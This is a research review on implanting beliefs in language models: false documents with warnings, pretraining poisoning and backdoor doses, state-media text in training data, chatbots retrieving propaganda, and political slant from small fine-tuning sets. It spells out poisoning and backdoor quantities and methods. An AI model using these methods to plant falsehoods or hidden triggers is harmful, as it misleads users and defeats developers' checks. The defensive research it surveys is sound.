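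The equal losses are good evidence that the model can respect the warnings and still predict the documents just as well, so the documents alone don't determine what it comes to believe. It is less clear why the model abandons the better solution. The 150 answers may have taught it a habit of denial in conversation while its weights otherwise already encoded the eruption as real, and the habit may then have worn off. Probing the model's activations during the first phase would help distinguish this from a real change of belief that later reversed. The team calls the explanation partial and leaves the origin of the bias open.

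Their training method could also be part of the cause. They fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, and the result held at ranks up to 64, the highest their training service allowed. They agreed with readers that it would be worth testing whether the effect persists when training all the weights or using the lower learning rates of pretraining.

Penman tried to make the warning effective. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss. Penman built small networks that add a correction to this gradient while the model trains on false documents that carry no warnings. Penman adjusted these networks until the trained model answered like a copy that had not been trained on the documents but was told in its prompt that they were fictional. The networks then worked on documents they had never processed. Between 76 and 94 per cent of the model's answers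 treated the false claims as false, depending on the subject, and its scores on general tests did not fall.

A simpler method did about as well or better on Sheeran and the dentist. While the model trains on the documents, it also trains to match the answers of a copy that has been told the documents are fiction. This method requires someone to write new questions for every subject. Penman's networks take about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips to develop for each model and type of label, and they stop working if the learning rate is lower than the one used to develop them. Results from both methods confirm that a model can learn what a document says and also that it is false, at least at 8 billion weights.

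### Disclaimers, and chats that tell the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues had already found in 2025 that disclaimers in training documents barely changed models' belief in plausible claims, though they reduced belief in egregious ones. They opened every document with a line saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and identified which parts were untrue, and a more blatant one announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Putting the disclaimer into training conversations gave the same pattern.

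The studies agree on plausible claims but not on absurd ones. With warnings, belief in Mayne and colleagues' six claims still averaged 88.6 per cent, so it cannot have dropped far on most of them, and several are very strange. Slocum and colleagues' egregious class includes an inverse cube law of gravity, which conflicts with everything a model has learned about orbits and tides, whereas Mayne and colleagues' claim that Sheeran won a gold medal conflicts with the name of one winner and some knowledge of who Sheeran is. Warnings may only help when much of what the model has learned already conflicts with the claim. Mayne and colleagues also used different models and changed the recipe in ways they thought strengthened belief. The results seem to differ in degree rather than contradict each other, but settling this would require testing both sets of claims with a single recipe.

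A model will occasionally reject an absurd story even when it carries no label. One member of Mayne's team trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the disaster film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected that the learning rate had been too low, so the belief may never have been fully implanted.

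Slocum and colleagues found one way to prevent belief altogether. They trained the model on conversations with a system prompt that described a world in which the claim was true, said the description was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt for testing, the model didn't believe any of the claims, whether plausible or egregious. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in the egregious claims.

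They suggest that the instruction made the model play a role, so training changed how it plays the role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could copy the required answers from the system prompt, which contained the whole false story, without needing to store the story in its weights. A short experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of their paper supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to reply with a full document. This was enough to prevent any belief in the claim. If the result holds up, a developer who has to train on false material could protect a model by stating each claim in the prompt, with or without an instruction to pretend.

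### When documents contradict each other

Some readers of *Negation Neglect* objected that if models ignore labels such as "fiction", they should think Harry Potter is real. One author replied that the web is full of documents that describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. In pretraining, a model usually finds a false claim alongside other texts that contradict it, while the fine-tuning experiments supply thousands of documents that present the claim and no separate texts that contradict it.

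The same author recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero. The author gave this figure from memory, but it suggests that more than half the documents must assert an absurd claim for the model to believe it. The author gave no result for plausible claims.

The team had also looked for negation neglect in existing models, using scientific papers that journals had retracted. In some cases a model repeated a paper's findings when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. These were rough early tests, and the models may have learned the findings from copies published before the retraction.

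Slocum and colleagues cite *Impact of co-occurrence on factual knowledge of large language models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) for the view that when claims conflict, models adopt the one that appears more often. A 2026 study varied the proportions directly and found that frequency matters, but so does whether the false documents agree with one another.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The experiment tested how the model would divide its probability between correct and wrong solutions.

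Researchers usually answer this by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution, which can be misleading. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the other half contain one of ten equally common errors. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov instead adds up all the errors that could have occurred:

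share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)).

A model with 86 million weights, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, modestly favoured the right ones when the errors were random but not when they followed one rule. It scored 59.0 per cent against random errors and 48.8 per cent against rule-based ones, where 50 per cent means no preference. The small shortfall from 50 is mostly because the wrong answers were slightly shorter.

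Changing the proportions widened the gap. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons. When 80 per cent did, it preferred the false solution in 90 per cent. Direct comparison is fair because a single rule gives only one wrong answer per problem. Random errors were much less effective. When there were four for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36.1 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent expected from its frequency.

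The paper's title refers to the idea that a model favours whatever it can store most compactly. One rule is easy to store, while thousands of unrelated errors have to be memorised separately. Krestnikov tested this by making the false rule depend on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer table takes more storage, so the model should have favoured the correct solution more, but on the fair measure it did not. Whether the model could predict the error mattered more. In models with between 418 million and about 3 billion weights, the correct share was 54 to 57 per cent when the error was random and 43 to 45 per cent when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Even then, the correct solution remained more probable than the particular error in the training set.

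Models did favour the truth over one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. In a further test, which swapped names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs (changing every "France" to "Japan", for example), models again showed no preference for the true version. But all the models were trained from scratch, whereas someone who fine-tunes a finished model must overcome what it has already learned, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the results are consistent with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that removing contradictions from their drafts strengthened belief. A campaign whose articles agree has an advantage over one that spreads many incompatible rumours, even if both publish the same number of pages.

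### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also learn to favour one kind of source over another. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies in different styles. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an earlier Meta model, on both and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. Details in newspaper style beat those in novel style 63.9 per cent of the time and those in social-media style 60.7 per cent of the time. Correctly spelled text beat poorly spelled text 59.5 per cent of the time. Within one family of models, the larger ones favoured newspaper style more strongly.

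Li and colleagues suspected that models learn these preferences because newspapers agree with other texts more often than novels do. To test this, they added neutral biographies of some of the people, which supported either the newspaper-style or the novel-style version. When the two styles received equal support, the preference for newspapers vanished. When the novel-style versions received nine times as much support, the preference reversed, even for people with no added biographies. The model also came to favour a made-up newspaper's account of new people if that newspaper's statements had usually matched the other biographies.

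*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* had reported a similar effect a year earlier. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights to answer questions about them. Other training sentences stated whom each string stood for, and began with one meaningless tag if they were right and another if they were wrong. The researchers then trained the model on new sentences with the same tags but no questions. It learned more from the sentences with the reliable tag, although the difference was small, and in one test it learned most from sentences with a tag it had never seen.

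Slocum and colleagues found that respected names make no difference, which seems to conflict with this result, but their documents all agreed, so no respected institution was set against a doubtful one. Li and colleagues also measured only moderate preferences, around 60 to 40, even when the two sources directly contradicted each other. An institution's reputation may affect which claim a model favors when the evidence is nearly balanced, but add little when thousands of documents already agree.

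The tag experiment also suggests a way to make warnings work. A model learned to discount sentences with a particular tag because other training text showed that they were wrong. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* came with no such evidence, and models have probably seen few documents annotated in that way. Training a model on many labelled falsehoods, together with documents that tell the true story, might teach it what the label means and how to apply it to new claims. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results.

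## How much of the pretraining data must carry the claim, and does web propaganda reach that level?

In the most direct experiment so far, about one token in 100,000 was enough to shift small models towards a false claim during pretraining. That is roughly a million tokens per claim, close to the amount that works in fine-tuning, though the test of belief was easy and the models were weak. In Chinese-language web data about Chinese politics, the share of text that matches state media is many times higher than one in 100,000. The dispute over Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, is mostly about chatbots that find its articles through web search while answering, rather than about pretraining.

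Unlike someone who fine-tunes a model, a propagandist who posts pages on the web can't choose the rest of the training data or when training stops. The pages are scattered among billions of others, and the model keeps training on unrelated text long after it has processed any one of them.

### How a fact builds up

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of a single exposure to a passage. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish them along with the training data, and resumed pretraining with extra passages added. The passages described things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the model could not already know them. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a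 new paraphrase each time. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a key phrase in a sentence copied from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a new sentence that combined several parts of the passage.

Each time the model trained on the passage, the probability rose within a few dozen steps, then fell as training moved on to other text. Over ten exposures, the gains accumulated faster than they faded. The gains were largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined parts of it, though these smaller gains also faded most slowly.

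To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues define the share of the gain that the model retains as

R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)],

where ℓ is the log probability of the phrase and t counts the training steps since the peak that followed the last reading. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when training on other text has erased the whole gain. Plotted against the logarithm of t, it falls along a nearly straight line:

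R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁).

The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a version with 7 billion weights, halfway through the pretraining stages examined, *a* was 0.25 for copied sentences after word-for-word repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. Exact repetition produced the bigger gain at first, but the two gains were about equal by the end of the 2,000-step run. A campaign that posts the same article everywhere loses much of its early advantage over one that rewrites it, even before developers remove duplicates from their data.

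Suppose the line reaches zero after τ steps. If a fact appears less than once every τ steps, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. They infer it by extending the fitted lines, and expect the true value to differ between facts, partly because other texts may conflict with some of them. If this account is right, whether a model learns a claim depends on the share of the data that carries it, which determines how many steps pass between exposures.

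The larger of the two models tested gained more from each reading than the smaller one. A version already trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so a claim doesn't become easier to learn late in pretraining. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 text sequences per training step to 128, each reading had a stronger immediate effect, but the gain faded sooner and the threshold, counted in tokens, shrank by a factor of dozens. Fine-tuning runs use even smaller batches, which is one reason to doubt that the amount of data needed to implant a claim is the same in fine-tuning as in pretraining.

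Later work suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining text, counted how often a fact's subject and answer appeared together during stretches of 20,000 training steps. Those counts alone did not explain which facts the model learned or forgot over the same stretch. When a fact first appears, and how the text refers to its subject, may also matter.

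Most false claims that anyone would want to plant are contradicted by other web pages, but Chang and colleagues' passages were not, since no other page discusses the fortieth government of Mars.

### A false claim planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted claims that contradict common knowledge. They trained OLMo-type models from scratch in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They measured the effect only after post-training, so the results apply to something like a finished chatbot.

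The planted text covered 100 comparisons. Fifty were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, with the favoured brand chosen at random. The other fifty were factual, and the planted answer was always wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Everest, that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant, or that Europe is larger than Africa. For each comparison, the researchers used 40 questions in training and kept another 10 for testing. They counted the planting as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence stating the planted answer than to one stating the reverse.

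The poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted answers on both kinds of comparison. One 7-billion-parameter model answered a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave made-up areas for both states. Model size had no clear effect on how well the poisoning worked. Post-training removed the effect of another attack, in which a secret phrase was meant to unlock harmful answers, but it left the beliefs in place, possibly because its conversations have so little to do with printers or mountains.

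The paper's appendix lists examples of the comparisons but doesn't say how the planted text was split between them. The number of models allows a good guess. Zhang and colleagues announce 105 saved models, from seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Their four kinds of attack, one of which they ran at four different rates, account for exactly seven settings. That leaves a single setting for beliefs, which all 100 comparisons must have shared. If they shared it equally, each received

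0.001 × 100,000,000,000 / 100 = 1,000,000 tokens.

Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models typically began to believe a claim after training on 1 to 5 million tokens. Implanting a claim during pretraining seems to take no more text than that, even when the text is mixed with 100,000 times as much other text.

However, the two figures come from very different tests. Preferring a sentence to its reversed version is much easier than stating the claim unprompted in an open answer, and using the claim in another task is harder still. The test questions also closely resembled the training questions. The planted text had little variety. With 40 questions per comparison and answers about a sentence long, each exchange would have to recur several hundred times to fill a million tokens. In fine-tuning, similarly repetitive text taught models to repeat a claim but had little effect on tasks that never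 mentioned it.

The models had also learned less than a commercial model. They were trained on about 5 per cent of OLMo's usual data, and the largest averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained version. It should be easier to implant a false height for Mont Blanc in a model that has learned the heights of mountains less well.

Zhang and colleagues think an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining data. They cite an estimate that outsiders could tamper with at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers use. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of OLMo's data, so tampering with it alone could affect up to about 0.27 per cent of that data. Implanting one claim at the dose used in their experiment would take only 0.001 per cent.

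### Share or count?

OLMo's full dataset is about twenty times the size of the one in that experiment. Planting a claim there would take some 20 million tokens if the claim needs a fixed share of the data, but still only one million if it needs a fixed amount of text. The difference grows as developers train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that, at least for backdoors, success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the behaviour was writing gibberish. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, as developers do. The backdoor worked at every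 size with 250 planted documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

The same pattern held when the team trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of ordinary text. It also held for a second backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when the team planted examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5.

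These results don't fit easily with a threshold that depends on how far apart the readings are. In the largest run, the planted documents were on average about a billion tokens apart, roughly twenty times as far apart as in the smallest, with no visible difference in the result. Larger models learn more from each document, which could offset some of the dilution, but that can't explain why halving or doubling the ordinary text made no difference to a model of the same size. A backdoor may also fade unusually slowly because almost nothing else in the data involves its trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened, but only gradually.

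A false fact is in a different position. Ordinary text says nothing about a secret trigger, but it says a good deal about Mount Everest, and a bigger corpus says more. Let N be the number of ordinary documents, q the fraction of them that state the truth, and F the number of planted documents that state the falsehood. The falsehood's share of the documents on the subject is then

F / (F + qN).

For a trigger, q is zero and the share is 1 however large N becomes. Suppose instead that one ordinary document in a million says which mountain is highest, and that someone plants 10,000 that name Mont Blanc. The planted documents would outnumber the true ones by a hundred to one in a corpus of 100 million documents, but would only equal them in a corpus of 10 billion. Krestnikov's small models showed no clear preference when the numbers were equal. A fixed number of planted documents should therefore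 stop working against a well-known fact once the corpus is large enough.

For an obscure subject, such as a minor official or a new product, q may be so small that a few thousand planted documents could make up most of what a model reads about it, however large the corpus. The number of documents needed to implant a claim about such a subject might then stay nearly constant as the corpus grows. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues planted no beliefs, and Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate only for their gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001 per cent. Settling the question would require planting the same number of documents about familiar and unfamiliar subjects in corpora of several sizes.

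In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, which they generated for $5. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8 per cent. This rise is modest, as one would expect, because the web also has a great deal of accurate text about vaccines. But the articles made many different false claims, so each claim received less of the training data than each of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons did.

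The poisoned models in that study did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, which raises the question of whether a developer would notice planted text at all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's general quality falls as the poisoning rate ε rises. They measured quality by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is lower for better models. Their training runs roughly followed

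perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C · ε^a.

A simple argument gives an exponent of a = 2. Training on clean text brings the model to a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the weights away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues instead observed non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They prove that no theory in which everything varies smoothly with ε can generally produce such exponents.

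They explain that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and that when clean examples are scarce, a single planted one can outweigh them. They demonstrate this in a simplified regression problem, where q* describes how extreme the rare examples get and ε is the amount of poison. The damage grows as ε^(q*/(q*+2)) if each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, and as ε^(2−2/q*) if each has plenty. For q* = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

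That is a mathematical version of the obscure official example, but it concerns the overall quality of a model's text and does not directly measure belief. The training runs also used higher poisoning rates than the attack studies, and Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not extend to very low rates. They also need further assumptions to apply the regression problem to a language model. A developer could not use the formula to work out how visible one planted claim would be.

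### State media in the training data

A government can influence both parts of the ratio by publishing its own account many times and suppressing accounts that disagree. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated how much of the resulting material ends up in training data and in models' answers in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

They began with China, where they could identify the government's own wording. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. Then they searched for overlapping wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia.

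The 1.64 per cent is a share of the Chinese documents, not the whole dataset. A matching page may also contain other text, and the matches cover a wide range of messages. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the rate that Zhang and colleagues used for all their comparisons combined, although it is sixteen times as high. The figures for single subjects are more informative. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword, while the rate for football and the weather was close to the overall average. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official sites would remove little of this text.

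Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in what the models had memorised. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models produced the other ten. Several versions of GPT and Claude did so for 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases. They completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often.

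The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, a Meta model whose training data had contained relatively little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news matched to the scripted news by topic and date, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After each run, they gave the model standard post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese, and compared its answers with those of the original model.

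After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half if the training had no effect. The other two sets also moved the model in that direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 random web pages answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

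The comparison with unscripted news is the most valuable part of this experiment because it separates the effect of the government's wording from the effect of the events it describes. We can't tell from the 6,400 articles what share of a full corpus would have the same effect, because the model was trained on them in one concentrated batch after its original pretraining. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers moved, not how far, and it concerns a political leaning rather than acceptance of a particular false fact.

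Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking them identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each had originally been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the gap was bigger for the larger models: 88 per cent for Claude Opus against 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet, and 84 per cent for GPT-4o against 73 per cent for GPT-3.5. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party gave similar results. American companies developed all of these models, so the gap can't be due to the political line that Chinese developers must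 follow.

This result could also arise because people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China than people who write in English, whatever their government publishes. To test this, the researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the answers about its rulers were in its own language compared with English. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little or were slightly more favourable in English. The pattern was the same when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language.

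The pattern persists in newer models. Waight and colleagues repeat parts of the study with current models on a companion site, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. In countries with less open media, answers in the local language were again more favourable to those in power.

A correlation across countries can't establish the cause alone, since countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control is the one that fits all six. The evidence is strong for China, where they have the matching text, the memorised phrases and the training experiment. For the other countries, the evidence comes from the audits. No one outside the companies can train a commercial model without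 the state-coordinated text and see what changes.

### Claims that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's prompt. A false claim can reach a user this way without affecting the weights. One page near the top of the search results is enough, whereas teaching a model the claim in pretraining may take a million tokens. Wang and colleagues found that, for a believable claim, a prompt can work at least as well as training. An operator can exclude a website from search results within a day, but changing what the weights encode requires more training.

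The argument over the Pravda network is about whether chatbots learned its false stories in training or found them by searching the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the stories. The chatbots repeated them in 33 per cent of their answers. NewsGuard described this as the result of a deliberate effort to fill the web with text for AI models to absorb. But 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found those articles through a web search while answering.

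Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They questioned four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. Most of those references came in reply to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little. The team concludes that gaps in available information explain most cases better than successful manipulation of the models does.

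Much of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked for an article based on it. Its 33 per cent is closer to a worst case, while 5 per cent is closer to what someone with an ordinary question might encounter. The two studies are compatible if the network succeeds mainly where it has little competition. A search engine will return the only relevant page it finds, and a model trained on only one side of an obscure subject will tend to learn that side.

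Neither audit rules out that some of the claims have also entered the models' weights, and the network published enough text that they could have. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.8 billion tokens, enough for more than a thousand claims to get a million tokens each. However, much of this material republishes Russian state media and official channels, and developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before pretraining, so the amount that any model was trained on is unknown. A better test would put the same questions to models with search turned off, and compare one whose training data ended before a story first appeared with one whose data ended well after.

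## How many examples does it take to give a model a political position?

Training a chatbot on around a hundred short answers with a political slant can change how it responds on subjects that none of them mentions, and in one experiment fifty were enough. Waight and colleagues used 6,400 news articles to make Llama 2 more favourable to China's government, and implanting a false fact usually takes thousands of documents. These figures aren't directly comparable, though, because shifting a model's answers is easier than making it state a particular claim.

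### Fewer than 100 examples in 2021

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could bring a model's behaviour closer to a chosen set of values, and that this worked better on larger models. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) describe the method in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose the values, wrote texts that reflected them, fine-tuned the model and looked for questions on which it still fell short. Then they added texts to cover those gaps and trained again.

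People rated how well the model's answers fitted the target values, a program scored the answers for toxicity, and the researchers counted which words the model most often associated with particular social groups. The trained models did significantly better on all three measures. OpenAI wanted to improve the model's behavior, not give it a political position, so the result left open whether a similar dataset could move a model from one side of politics to the other.

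### A hundred answers about gender

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested how many examples it takes to give a model a left- or right-leaning position in American politics. They took survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4 write similar ones, for a total of about 6,000 on six subjects. GPT-4 then answered each question twice in under 100 words, once from the left and once from the right, without naming its side. One right-leaning answer grants that affordable higher education is a worthy goal, then argues that a free market does more to reduce inequality. The researchers call the dataset IdeoINST.

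To score a model, they collected its written answers and had GPT-4 label each one left, neutral or right. The score is

S = (number right − number left) / (number of answers),

which runs from −1, if every answer leans left, to +1, if every answer leans right. Three human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.70 and 0.73.

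Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one of six subjects at a time, after removing any question that also touched on another subject. The political slant still spread to the other subjects. The scores below are for GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning only on answers about the economy.

| Subject of the test questions | Before training | After left-leaning answers on the economy | After right-leaning answers on the economy |
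|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | −1.00 | +0.94 |
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | −0.79 | +0.83 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | −0.84 | +0.78 |
| Race | −0.82 | −0.97 | +0.70 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | −0.96 | +0.45 |
| Science | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.34 |

Llama-2-7B shifted less, and its shifts varied more across topics. Training on the same right-leaning economic data moved its score on race from −0.83 to +0.39, but training on right-leaning answers about guns did not change its score on immigration. Training on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its score on guns slightly to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25, because the model replaced some right-leaning answers with neutral ones.

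The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or all of the answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on the economy, immigration and race. Training on 100 left-leaning answers pushed the scores on the economy and race close to −1 and moved immigration from neutral to about −0.7. Using 500 added little. Training on 100 right-leaning answers shifted the scores on the economy and race far to the right but had almost no effect on immigration, which moved only slowly as the researchers added more answers.

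The right-leaning set was weaker than its label suggests. When GPT-4, the judge, classified the dataset's own answers, it rated only 43 per cent of the right-leaning answers on gender as right-leaning and 49 per cent as neutral, but it rated 98 per cent of the left-leaning answers as left-leaning. This may explain some of the difference between the two directions, and it makes the shift on the economy more impressive.

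Diluting the data didn't prevent the effect either. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted answers into Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions and replies. The slanted answers made up about 2 per cent of the mixture, but Llama's scores still moved substantially. Nobody tested whether 100 slanted answers would move them when diluted the same way.

The template for collecting answers inflates these scores because it included an instruction to give a response with a distinct political ideology, although it allowed a neutral one. The scores therefore measure which side a model takes when pushed to take one, and ordinary users rarely push it to. GPT-4 also both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have favored phrases it had written.

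The researchers addressed that second worry by using the Political Compass, a public test of 62 human-written questions, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. GPT-3.5 still moved right by between 0.63 and 0.89, depending on the training subject. Llama-2-7B moved right by only 0.03 to 0.34, though its leftward shifts were all above 0.5. A hundred examples can make a small model lean left on almost anything, but the evidence that they can make it lean right is weaker.

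### Positions between left and right

A campaign might want a model that speaks for one wing of a party rather than for the left or right as a whole. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained models for five positions, from progressive left through the centre to conservative right. In their scheme, the progressive left wants to ban fossil fuels immediately, while the ordinary left wants to move to renewable energy over a decade.

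They collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians on 65 subjects, and needed a way to place each politician on the scale. They used an existing score that depends on who supports whose bills. Let P be a table in which the entry Pᵢⱼ counts how often member i of Congress co-sponsored a bill that member j introduced. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate patterns:

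P = U · S · Vᵀ.

The strongest pattern mostly reflects how active each member is. The second strongest usually separates left from right, and a member's place on it becomes a score between 0 and 1.

Paschalides and colleagues then trained three open models, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3, in two stages, first towards the broad left or right and then towards one of the narrower positions. The training tasks included answering questions, completing party manifestos, ranking statements by how well they fitted an ideology, and analysing bills. One test had the models vote on real bills and compared their votes with those of politicians who held the same position. Fine-tuning significantly improved the match, and adding a prompt that named the ideology helped only a little more. The study supports the claim that models can learn these distinctions, but it does not show how few examples they need,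 because the team was not looking for the smallest dataset that would work.

### Slant from data that looks harmless

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether a company could accidentally give a model a political leaning by fine-tuning it on data meant for ordinary purposes. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples, with four passes over the data. One dataset contained answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose. The answers favored free markets in one version and redistribution in the other. Another dataset contained 100 answers about musical taste, in which a right-coded speaker preferred country music and a left-coded one preferred hip-hop. All the economics answers were factually defensible, and the data passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

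Graham and colleagues define two measures. A language model rates the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift on subject k is

Δₖ = mean lean after fine-tuning − mean lean before.

Breadth is the range of subjects outside the training data on which Δₖ clearly differs from zero. Amplification is the gap between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from putting five of the same training examples in the prompt of the original model:

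amplificationₖ = Δₖ(fine-tuned) − Δₖ(prompted).

Training on right-leaning economics moved answers on criminal justice, health, education and seven other subjects to the right by 0.19 on average, and training on left-leaning economics moved them to the left by 0.17. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, though answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

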